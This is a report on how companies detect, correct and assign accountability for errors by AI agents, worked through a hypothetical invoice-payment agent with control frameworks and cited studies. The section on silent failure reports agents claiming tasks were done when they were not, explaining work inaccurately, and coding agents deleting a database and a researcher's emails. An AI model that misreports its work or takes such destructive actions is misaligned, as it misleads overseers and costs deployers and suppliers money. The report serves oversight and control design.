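# Errors by AI agents in business workflows: detection, correction and accountability

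## What an AI agent does in a business process, and what counts as an error

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program that generates text, to pursue a goal over several steps and act through other software. Companies let agents match invoices, grant refunds, reconcile accounts and change customer records, often without a person approving each step. Agents make mistakes in this work, as clerks do. When a clerk pays the wrong supplier, a company has familiar methods from accounting, auditing and law for finding the payment, recovering the money, retraining the clerk and deciding who bears the loss. Most of these methods assume that a person did the work.

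An agentic AI system works toward a goal over several steps without being instructed at each one, according to *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator of auditors. In a non-agentic system, under the same guidance, a person prompts each action. A chatbot, for example, produces an answer, and a person decides what to do with it.

Rule-based automation has also acted without a person for decades, but it follows logic that a programmer wrote in advance. COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives and internal auditors, contrasts that fixed logic with the probabilistic output of a language model in its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). A rule-based bot handles the same input the same way every time. An agent can process an invoice layout that nobody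 foresaw, which is much of its appeal, but it may also read the same invoice differently on two occasions and present both readings with equal confidence.

### One run of an invoice agent

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, worth $1,200 on average. Its AI agent has authority to match each invoice to the purchasing records, approve it and schedule the payment. The invoices total $12 million a month, which over 20 working days is 500 invoices and $600,000 a day. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues business agents that do similar work, including agents for capturing invoices, handling exceptions and matching invoices to orders.

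The agent's goal is to process the day's invoices under the company's written procedure. One invoice bills $1,200 for 400 cartons at $3 each. The model first generates a plan: read the invoice, find the purchase order, find the warehouse's receipt, compare the three, check for an earlier payment, approve, and schedule payment. The agent then makes a tool call, a structured request to another program, asking the purchasing system for the order whose number appears on the invoice. The result, 400 cartons at $3 each, is added to the text from which the model generates its next step. A second call fetches the receipt, which also shows 400 cartons. Accountants call this comparison of order, receipt and invoice a three-way match. Since everything agrees and the agent finds no earlier payment, it marks the invoice as approved and enters a payment for the due date, when the bank will move the money.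 It then reports the invoice as processed. The recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results is called the run's trace.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on interviews and a survey of practitioners, found that 68% of the deployed agents it studied ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The figure is a year old. Ten steps are enough to take an invoice from the inbox to the payment queue, which requires only seven or eight.

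### Three standards of error

An agent's action is an error if it departs from the instruction, company policy or the facts. An action can meet one of these standards and fail another, and the carton invoice example includes an error of each kind.

Suppose the agent is told to pay on the due date but schedules the $1,200 payment for tomorrow. The supplier and the amount are right, but the company loses a few weeks' use of the money. In a second case, company policy requires a phone call to the supplier before any payment to a new bank account. The carton supplier writes to say it has changed banks, and the agent updates the record and pays without calling. The letter was genuine, so the supplier receives the money, but the agent broke policy and would also have paid a fraudster who sent a similar letter. In a third case, the warehouse recorded 400 cartons when only 340 arrived. The agent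 followed its instruction and the policy, but the company overpaid by $180.

The overpayment in the last example may not be the agent's fault, since a careful clerk with the same records would have paid it too. That matters a good deal for assigning blame, but much less for finding and recovering the money, because the company is $180 short either way. "Error" here therefore means any wrong result, whether or not the agent was at fault.

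The bank-account case raises the opposite doubt, since nobody lost anything. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, would pass such a run because they score only the end result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service had scored as successes, checking whether the agent had also followed policy, respected the customer's wishes and reported its data and actions accurately. They found violations in between 27% and 78% of these runs. The range is rough because another language model did the judging, and a manual review of 131 cases also found flaws in the benchmark. Even at the low end, a company that checked only whether the right sum reached the right account would miss a violation in about one in four apparently successful runs.

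Data faithfulness, one of Cao and colleagues' tests, is similar to the factual standard but weaker, because it checks only whether the agent accurately reports what its tools returned. The agent in the carton case passes, since the receipt did show 400. Finding the missing 60 requires evidence from outside the run, such as a recount in the warehouse.

### How outputs go wrong

The FRC's guidance sorts deficient language-model outputs into five kinds. It is written for audit firms that use AI in their own audits, and the harm it addresses is a poor audit rather than a wrong payment. But the categories describe language-model output in general, so they apply easily to invoices too.

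| Deficiency | What it means | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model makes information up | The invoice carries no order number, and the agent supplies a plausible one that belongs to a different order |
| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is missing | The agent records the charge on page one but not the $200 credit on page two |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | "On hold pending inspection" turns into "awaiting payment" in the agent's summary |
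| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion lacks support or does not follow | The supplier's last twelve invoices matched, so the agent concludes that this one does and skips the receipt |
| Inconsistency | The output conflicts with itself or, without a reason, with earlier output | The agent accepts a freight charge on Monday and rejects the same charge on Tuesday |

Omissions are hard to spot because they leave no incorrect output to check. COSO gives an illustrative case, "The Vanishing Accrual", in which an AI process records expected costs based on past invoices. One supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the process misses the change, and the monthly cost never enters the books. The accounting team notices only when it analyses variances at the end of the month.

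All five describe the model's output. The FRC treats bad inputs separately, including unclear instructions and outdated reference documents, and adds a risk that arises when components work together, which it calls amplification. An error too small to matter in one component grows as other components, or the same one again, process it further. Suppose the invoice reader makes a small error, reading invoice number 7731 as 7781. The company has already paid 7731, but the duplicate check looks for 7781 and finds nothing, so the company pays the $1,200 a second time. The supplier's spending history now includes the duplicate, so the next unusual bill from that supplier looks a little more normal.

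Two related risks in the FRC's guidance can arise without an initial mistake of that kind. Information can lose its meaning as it passes through several components, even if each works properly, and one component can misinterpret another's output. For example, if a component that reads invoices passes on "1.200", written in the continental European style, to a payment program that expects a decimal point, $1,200 becomes $1.20.

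*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how fast small errors build up. It had 19 models edit real documents, including an accounting ledger, and then undo each edit, so that a perfect model would end with the original. The documents GPT 5.4 handled scored 94.3 out of 100 for similarity to the originals after two interactions and 71.5 after twenty. This shows accumulation more than amplification, because the score would have ended near 56 if every pair of interactions had done the same proportional damage as the first. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and an invoice agent that changes single fields in a database runs less risk than a model that rewrites whole files. Even so, a short trial is a poor guide to how an agent will perform over a long chain of work. Two models that scored almost the same after two interactions finished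 16 points apart.

### Silent failure

Some agent failures are easy to notice. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of incidents published by a professional body for accountants, includes a coding agent that deleted the database of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds while the founder was watching, and another that kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails until the researcher switched the computer off. The damage was serious, but nobody had to search for the error. An ordinary crash is even easier to find, because the program stops and an error code triggers an alarm.

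A silent failure is a run that ends with the wrong result but raises no error message. The software reports success, and the agent's closing message looks normal. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied one form of it called false success, in which the agent says it has finished the task but the database shows otherwise. Of 9,876 runs in simulated customer service, 1,730 failed, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those, or about 6% of all runs. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, so the gap only suggests that independent checking reduces false successes.

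Sometimes an agent's error starts in a tool it uses. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven of them answered at least one such query with no sign of an error in the reply, for instance by ignoring a misnamed filter, and some counts were up to 691 times too large. An invoice agent could misname the filter when asking for one supplier's open orders, receive every supplier's orders and match the invoice to another supplier's order. When Dip and colleagues planted similar faults in a test, three frontier models gave a wrong number in 70% of the runs.

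Agents also make errors when a system's reply is unclear. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 openly downloadable models on tasks in which the first attempt to change a record returned an ambiguous status. In 235 of the 310 episodes where this happened, the agent managed neither to look up the record nor to retry. Agents completed 67 of 180 tasks when the change had gone through and 14 of 180 when it had not. An invoice agent that fails in the second case could leave a supplier unpaid. The test did not include the leading closed models, which may do better.

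A reviewer also cannot settle the matter by reading the agent's explanation. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose query included trial accounts, although its explanation listed them as excluded. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and found a worse version of this problem, in which the model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. Failures in that system went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, despite 4,286 automated tests. Because these durations come from a single system, they illustrate the problem but cannot be used to estimate how long such failures usually last. In 60 days, the invoice agent would process 20,000 invoices totaling $24 million.

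Complaints from outside the company reveal only some errors. A supplier will phone if a $1,200 payment does not arrive but may not if it arrives twice, so a company that waits for complaints will tend to miss its overpayments.

### One faulty instruction, thousands of cases

Besides the day's request, the agent's instructions include standing prompts, reference documents, tool descriptions and written procedures. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) treats errors and gaps in all of these as sources of failure. Suppose someone updates the invoice procedure and types a price tolerance of 5% where policy says 0.5%. If 2,000 of the month's invoices exceed the order price by 2%, the agent approves them all. The overcharges average $24, too little for anyone to notice, but they total $48,000 a month.

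Ten clerks would probably not have failed in this way. If one misremembered the tolerance, about 200 of those invoices would be wrongly approved, but eventually a colleague would reject a bill from the same supplier and someone would ask why. The agent applies the wrong figure to every invoice, so no such disagreement arises. Once somebody has found the faulty line, though, this uniformity makes the affected invoices easy to identify, because a search for those between 0.5% and 5% over the order price finds them all.

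### The parties and the vocabulary of control

The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work. The developer makes the model or the agent product. Often one firm trains the model and another builds invoice software around it. A developer that sells its product is a vendor. The owner is the named person at the deployer who answers for the agent and has the authority to change or stop it, in this case the head of accounts payable. The suppliers are affected third parties, who have no say in how the deployer configures the agent but can lose money through its mistakes.

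The deployer, the vendor and the supplier each have only partial information. COSO points out that a deployer that buys from a vendor has limited visibility into training data and model updates. The vendor may never see the deployer's ledger, and the supplier sees only whether it has been paid.

Accountants and auditors use "control" for a procedure that prevents or detects errors. A payment system that blocks payments to unconfirmed bank accounts is a preventive control. Reconciliation is a detective control, in which someone compares two independently kept records of the same thing, such as the company's ledger and the supplier's statement, and explains every difference.

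COSO, in full the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, wrote a widely used account of how controls fit together. Its 2013 framework divides internal control into five components, with 17 principles beneath them. The control environment concerns responsibility and expected conduct, and naming the head of accounts payable as owner belongs there. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, and doing so again when something changes, such as the vendor's model. Control activities are the procedures themselves, like the block on unconfirmed accounts. Information and communication covers who needs to know what: staff should hear about a new price tolerance before it takes effect. Under monitoring activities, the company checks that the controls still work. (A "monitor" in the engineering sense is something narrower, a program or model that reads runs or outputs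 and flags those that look wrong.)

The framework sets no acceptable error rate for an invoice agent. COSO suggests that for probabilistic systems, the definition of a control failure may have to change from a single pass or fail to tolerances on several measures.

Assurance is an independent party's evidence-based conclusion about whether a system or statement meets stated criteria. It differs from a control because the party is independent. When the head of accounts payable reviews a sample of the agent's payments, that is a control, however thorough the review. An outside auditor who tests the same payments against written criteria and reports a conclusion is providing assurance.

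## Setting the agent's authority and naming a responsible person

Before the invoice agent handles its first real bill, the company decides which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. The company also names a person responsible for what the agent does. The two decisions depend on each other because that person can take responsibility only within limits they know and can enforce.

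### What the agent may do alone

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent's freedom into two parts. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is how far the agent can choose its own steps. The company can narrow either one. An invoice agent that follows a fixed seven-step procedure has little autonomy, but its action-space is large if it can send $600,000 a day to suppliers.

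The guide describes how the software company Dayos divided up its own IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. For another 30%, such as changes to the chart of accounts, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos gives no error rates, so the case does not show how well the method works.

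IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for approval, but it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The invoice agent only schedules payments, so a clerk can cancel one until its due date. An agent that paid every invoice on arrival would need tighter limits.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a review costs $6, which buys about eight minutes of a clerk's time at $45 an hour, and 1% of payments are wrong. The company then spends $600 on reviews for every wrong payment among them, so review pays only if the average error would cost more than $600. That assumes reviewers catch every error. If they catch 70%, the threshold rises to about $857. In general:

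break-even loss per error = cost of a review ÷ (share of payments that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers catch)

The loss here is the money the company would not otherwise get back. A duplicate payment of $1,200 exceeds the threshold, but if the company usually recovers half of such payments later, the expected loss is $600 and the review is not worth its cost.

The calculation also shows which invoices to review. In the worst case, where every error loses the full invoice amount, review is worthwhile only for invoices above about $857. Suppose 2,500 of the month's 10,000 invoices exceed that amount and total $10 million, while the other 7,500 total $2 million. Reviewing the larger invoices costs $15,000 and prevents $70,000 of losses, while reviewing the smaller ones costs $45,000 and prevents only $14,000. If an error typically loses only a tenth of the invoice amount, the threshold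 rises to roughly $8,570.

These figures are rough. Nobody knows the error rate before launch, so the company has to estimate it from a trial in which people check everything. The formula also treats each error as separate. When one faulty instruction affects 2,000 invoices, a reviewer who spots the first bad payment may prevent most of the others, which makes it worthwhile to review some small payments. Finally, the formula uses an average loss, which doesn't show that a rare error, such as a payment to a fraudster's bank account, could be very large. The company may want a person involved where this could happen, whatever the formula gives.

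With the worst-case threshold rounded down to $850, the invoice agent's authority might look like this:

| Action | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and receipts | Alone | Changes no records |
| Put an invoice on hold | Alone | A clerk can release it |
| Schedule a matched payment of up to $850 to a confirmed account | Alone | Review costs more than it saves |
| Schedule a larger payment, or one where the records disagree | With approval | Larger loss or higher chance of error |
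| Make a first payment to a new supplier | With approval | No payment history to compare |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Barred | Policy requires a phone call by a person |
| Change its own instructions or limits | Barred | The agent could widen its own authority |

### Credentials, limits and a stop rule

Writing these rules into the agent's prompt does not enforce them, because language models sometimes fail to follow instructions. IMDA prefers controls that work regardless of what the model generates. For example, the invoice agent's database account would not have permission to change suppliers' bank details. An agent without permission to delete records could not have caused the PocketOS deletion.

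The agent also needs its own account. If it works through a clerk's login, the system will record the clerk as approving 500 invoices a day, and nobody will be able to tell which ones the clerk saw. IMDA advises companies to give each agent a unique identity, tie it to a person or department, and keep a central register of all agent identities. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

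When one agent serves several people, the company has to check all of the agent's permissions together. Many companies let one clerk create suppliers and another pay them, so that neither can invent a supplier and pay it. An agent that acts for both clerks could create a fake supplier and then pay it.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, go further and recommend that agents hold no standing access. Under their approach, permission to schedule payment of invoice 7731 would begin when the agent needed it and end when the payment entered the queue. They also warn that individually authorised steps can add up to a result that nobody authorised. A thousand payments of $800 would each fall under the $850 limit but together come to $800,000, more than a normal day's total.

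Limits on totals address that problem. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's guide, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, which is base salaries plus a margin. Hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The invoice company could set a daily ceiling of 750 payments and $900,000, 50% above a normal day. This would limit the damage if the agent started paying far too much, but it would miss smaller errors. The mistyped price tolerance that cost $48,000 a month would add only $2,400 to a normal day's $600,000.

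A stop rule states what halts the agent, who can halt it and how the work continues. The invoice agent might stop when it reaches either ceiling, or when reviewers reject more than 5 of the last 100 payments they checked, about seven times the number expected from the earlier figures. It would also stop scheduling payments that need approval whenever the approval system fails, in line with IMDA's advice to deny such actions by default. Any clerk could stop the agent, but only its owner could restart it. Clerks would process urgent invoices by hand in the meantime, so they would need to retain that skill, which IMDA warns staff can lose once agents take over the work.

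### COSO on ownership and divided powers

In its February 2026 guidance, COSO recommends giving each generative AI tool a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls. COSO adds that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure", so a head of accounts payable who owns an agent would need enough training to interpret its performance figures.

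An agent's behaviour depends on many items that different people maintain. COSO recommends a responsibility matrix for prompts, the data that the agent retrieves and the rules that transform data. The usual format, known as RACI, lists who is responsible for the work, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. For the invoice agent, part of it could read:

| Item | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
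|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing prompt | Automation engineer | Head of accounts payable | Purchasing manager | Payables clerks |
| Written invoice procedure | Policy editor | Financial controller | Head of accounts payable | Automation engineer |
| Rules for converting invoice formats | Automation engineer | Head of accounts payable | Purchasing manager | Payables clerks |

The policy editor typed 5% instead of 0.5%, but this matrix makes the financial controller accountable for the mistake. The head of accounts payable still has to stop the agent and organise the correction.

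COSO also wants companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its outputs. Someone with both powers might loosen the price tolerance and then approve the resulting payments. Giving the owner authority to make changes partly conflicts with this separation, especially if the owner also reviews payments. One solution is to let the head of accounts payable order a change without having the login to make it. The engineer enters the new setting, and the financial controller checks it against policy before it takes effect. A small company without three suitable people could ask someone outside the department to approve changes.

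In COSO's example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue with enough context for a person to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the change is logged. A sample of the entries posted under the new setting is then checked.

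The company has to validate the threshold by testing how often matches above it are wrong. If 0.1% are wrong, reviewing one is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $8,570. If 5% of the matches below the threshold are wrong, reviewing one of those is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $171. A confidence score that separates good matches from bad ones that well would save a great deal of reviewing, but one that does not would have reviewers checking the wrong invoices.

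How a person approves the agent's work affects how much evidence COSO expects. COSO says management is relying on the AI when it uses the system's output as evidence that a financial-reporting control works. Approving a posting after reading only the agent's match counts as reliance, but repeating the match from the original documents, for all items or a sample, does not. When a company relies on the AI, COSO expects fuller evidence, including the prompt, the configuration and the model version.

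### Singapore's framework and its May revision

Singapore's government launched the first version of its governance framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital development ministry (MDDI) stressed that humans are ultimately accountable. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

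IMDA's framework has four parts: limit the risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. COSO's guidance starts from a single owner, whereas IMDA's framework divides duties among groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. A company can follow both approaches by giving the agent one owner and still holding the security team to its own duties.

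The May edition includes an example from the accounting firm PwC, whose Singapore office has an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use-case owner answers for responsible use and human oversight, and a technology risk team advises on controls. The development team builds the system and manages model changes, which end users would be badly placed to notice. Subject specialists approve each draft.

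Version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The January text already asked for unique identities, minimal access and human approval at important points. The revision makes several of these more specific:

| Subject | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Include reversibility, autonomy and task complexity | Adds system complexity and use of outside providers |
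| Agent identity | Unique, with a link to a person, department or supervising agent where needed | Adds cryptographic verification and a central register |
| Checking human oversight | Regular audits, with no measures given | Adds tracking of how often and how fast reviewers overrule or approve |
| Suppliers of agents | One group for platforms and finished systems | Separates platform providers from system providers and app developers |
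| Changes after launch | Gradual rollout and monitoring | Adds formal review of changes, graded by risk |

The override rate is the share of agent actions that reviewers reject or change. IMDA suggests that a low rate may mean reviewers are approving actions without looking at them, but it may equally mean that the agent makes few errors. If 1% of 2,500 payments reviewed in a month are wrong, reviewers who catch every error would override 25, and reviewers who catch 70% would override 17 or 18. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The rate would reveal a reviewer who never rejects anything, but it would do little to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

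Distinguishing platform providers from system providers helps companies assign obligations in contracts. An invoice company may buy its agent from one firm, which built it on a second firm's platform with a third firm's model. When an update causes errors, the contract needs to show which firm had to give notice. IMDA advises companies to put such obligations in writing, ask vendors for logs of tool calls, and restrict what the agent can access if the vendor will not provide enough visibility.

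### The moral crumple zone

A named owner can become a convenient person to blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing emergency.

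The head of accounts payable could end up in a similar position. Suppose the vendor updates the model overnight, and the new version starts reading credit notes as invoices. The head of accounts payable did not choose the update, was not told about it and does not hear about the errors until three weeks later, but is still the owner according to the company's documents.

In an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information officers (CIOs) and chief technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, according to Davison (2026), in *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*. Of all the executives surveyed, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track. These are self-reports, and executives have some reason to understate how much control they have, but the complaint is specific enough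 to take seriously.

The best reply to Elish is that accountability must come with the means to exercise it. Experts in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) likewise say that the authority of chief information security officers (CISOs) must match their accountability. The invoice agent's owner therefore needs authority, information and time.

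Authority means the owner can stop the agent without asking anyone and refuse a vendor's update until someone has tested it. Information means access to the agent's traces, notice of every change to its model or instructions, and the results of reconciliations. Time is the easiest to check. The 2,500 larger invoices come to 125 reviews a day. At eight minutes each, these take almost 17 hours, which is work for slightly more than two full-time reviewers. If the head of accounts payable has one spare hour a day, that leaves 29 seconds per invoice.

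A company that cannot supply these things can either reduce the agent's authority until the owner can manage it or hold accountable the executive who chose to run the agent without enough reviewers. Even a well-equipped owner will not foresee everything that a model does, so it makes more sense to judge owners on their decisions than on every loss. Those decisions include whether they stopped the agent when the stop rule required it and whether they acted on earlier warnings. COSO's call for consequences for "negligent oversight" is consistent with that standard. Who must compensate a supplier or customer is a separate legal question.

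### Whom companies would blame

When no one is named as responsible for an AI agent, some people blame the software. In one experiment, managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, a human employee called Alex or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. Across all managers, the differences were small and not statistically significant, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. But managers whose companies already had AI employees monitored ALEX-3's work 16% less intensively than work from the unnamed tool. These managers' sense of personal accountability also fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8, The State of Brand reports. One participant described colleagues who say "Kevin made a mistake" when their company's agent gets something wrong.

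Results from a subgroup are weaker evidence than an effect across the whole sample, and these managers may differ from others in more than their companies' job titles. Still, companies can easily describe the agent as a tool and name a person responsible for it. Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, told Fortune (2026) that an AI cannot be hired, fired or given a performance review, so a human has to be responsible for the process.

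Companies disagree about who should be accountable for an agent's errors. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports on a survey by the communications company 8x8, in which 52% of technology leaders held the CIO accountable, even when others have control. In an Asana survey of workers, described by Startups Magazine, 20% blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) notes that other studies point to the vendor or the board.

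The IANS and Artico Search survey asked CISOs a broader question, namely which executive has primary accountability for AI governance. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, gives the results by annual revenue:

| Company revenue | CISOs surveyed | Most common answer | CISO's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO, 26% | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | CIO, 38% | 11% |
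| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

Between 15% and 19% in each group said no single executive was accountable. The figures for the largest companies are shaky because only 73 respondents worked at them, so 22% is 16 people, and 13 chose the CIO. An executive who owns AI governance for a whole company cannot follow each agent closely. The head of accounts payable knows what a correct payment looks like and the CIO may not, but the CIO's staff probably control the agent's credentials. A company therefore needs an owner for each agent as well as an executive responsible for all of them.

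Companies do not always settle the matter after an incident. In another IBM-commissioned survey, four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those organisations, 40% reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some of the others may already have had adequate policies, but the survey relies on executives' own accounts and cannot show how many.

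### When agents of several organisations interact

An owner's authority applies only within the company. The invoice agent's owner can stop that agent but has no control over a supplier's billing agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

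When a company runs all the agents involved, it needs little beyond the arrangements described so far. If its invoice reader passes a wrong number to its payment agent, the person responsible for both agents, or an executive above their two owners, can stop both.

In the federated setting, the organisations have to allocate responsibility before anything goes wrong. For example, a supplier's agent submits invoices on a purchasing platform, and a company's agent pays them. The supplier's agent corrects a spelling mistake on a $1,200 invoice and resends it under a new number. The company's agent treats it as a new bill and pays twice. Both agents followed their instructions, and neither company could see the other's trace.

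Platform rules could have assigned the duties in advance. The supplier would be responsible for marking corrected invoices as replacements, the company for checking each bill against its order, and the platform operator for verifying both agents' identities and keeping the message log. The rules would also state who may suspend an agent, how quickly each side must report a suspected error, and who refunds a duplicate payment while the parties investigate. Such rules bind only the organisations that accept them, and an enforcement clause has little effect if the platform operator never uses it.

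Delegation makes this harder because the company may not know that the supplier's agent has handed the correction to a subcontractor's agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka call each such handover a potential accountability gap. One model in their paper records every delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify, so an investigator can follow the chain back to an organisation. The record identifies who delegated the task, but the parties still have to agree who answers for the result.

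In an open environment, the parties whose agents interact may have no agreement with each other. Reid and colleagues find that the available controls increasingly lie outside the deploying organisation's reach, in shared frameworks and public infrastructure. The company can still control its own agent's authority. It could let the invoice agent receive messages from unknown agents but bar it from making payments based on them, and have a clerk confirm who sent the bill.

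## Catching errors with automatic checks

Even with the limits on the invoice agent's authority, about 7,500 payments a month go out without a person seeing them first. Automatic checks are programs that examine the agent's work and hold or flag whatever looks wrong. COSO advises companies to treat a generative model's outputs as claims that need validation, but the available checks vary considerably in reliability. Fixed rules are the most predictable, while a second language model's assessment may itself be wrong.

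### Rules for a single invoice

A format rule tests whether a value has the right form, such as an order number with eight digits. A range rule tests whether a value is plausible, such as a unit price within 0.5% of the order price. Both run in milliseconds, before a payment enters the queue. If a carton supplier has never billed less than $300, a range rule with that minimum stops a $1.20 payment caused by misreading "1.200", meaning 1,200, as a decimal.

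Neither rule catches a wrong value that looks normal, and capable agents make many such errors. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, 85% of the faulty attempts by Claude and GPT agents were due to misread instructions and poor professional judgment. Only 13% were due to errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, compared with 47% for weaker agents. Some agents paid the full monthly salary twice a month. Each payment has a valid format and matches the salary on file, so only a rule about the monthly total would stop it.

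In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted 300 single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk to measure what a set of rules catches. Eight rules caught every fault of four types, such as a refund without an eligibility check, but none of the other two types, in which the agent looked up the wrong thing or added an invented promise to its reply. Adding a rule that required lookups in a set order caught all 50 wrong lookups and flagged none of the correct runs. But the new rule also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. Agents can do acceptable work in a different order from the one a rule requires, so a rule strict enough to catch every deviation will also flag much of that work.

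Rules also fail on inputs that their author did not foresee. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated the tax filings of fictitious Brazilian companies, planted defects in them and compared a rules engine with AI auditors. The engine found 28 of 30 defects of the kind that rules can detect, such as duplicate postings and entries that do not balance, with 11 false alarms. It had no rules for defects that call for judgment, such as personal spending booked as a business expense, and found none of those. In a later test, where delivery stamps gave the month as a word, an expanded set of rules missed all 15 affected defects, while an AI auditor found them all. A new rule for that date format recovers all 15, but someone has to notice the gap before adding it.

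### Duplicates and control totals

The usual duplicate check, run before payment, searches for an earlier invoice with the same supplier and number. It is almost completely reliable when both invoice numbers are recorded correctly. It misses a duplicate of invoice 7731 if the agent reads the number as 7781, and a corrected invoice that the supplier resends under a new number.

A looser check ignores the invoice number and looks for the same supplier and amount within the past 35 days. It catches both cases but also flags every fixed monthly charge, such as rent and cleaning. If the company receives 300 such bills a month, the check flags 300 valid invoices. Exempting charges under a standing contract removes most of these false alarms. The check still misses a duplicate bill for a slightly different amount, or one under a second record for the same supplier.

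A control total compares what went into a process with what came out. Suppose 500 invoices worth $600,000 arrive on Monday. By the end of the day, the agent has scheduled 489 payments worth $586,200 and put 10 invoices worth $12,600 on hold. Those add up to 499 invoices worth $598,800, so one invoice for $1,200 is missing. No rule that checks invoices one at a time could find it, because the agent produced no output to test. The control total reveals the omission the same evening, though it doesn't identify the invoice.

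The total doesn't change when errors cancel out or when the right amount goes to the wrong supplier. To catch a wrong supplier, accountants have long used a hash total, a sum of numbers that has no meaning of its own. If the company adds up the supplier account numbers on Monday's invoices and again on the scheduled and held items, a swapped supplier will almost always change the sum. The company has to calculate the incoming figures before the agent handles the invoices. Otherwise, an invoice that the agent loses on arrival will be missing from both sets of figures.

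### Reconciliation with a record the agent cannot edit

The agent can write to the company's ledger but not to the bank's statement, so a program that compares the two every morning will find any payment that the ledger shows but the bank never made, or made for a different amount. This is the most direct check on an agent that reports success when nothing happened, and it usually catches the error within a day of the payment's due date.

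Comparing the ledger with the bank statement won't catch a duplicate payment, because both show two payments of $1,200. The supplier's statement would show a $1,200 credit in the company's favour, but suppliers commonly send statements once a month, so a duplicate from the second of the month may stay hidden for four weeks. None of these records would reveal the 60 missing cartons, because they all reflect a delivery of 400.

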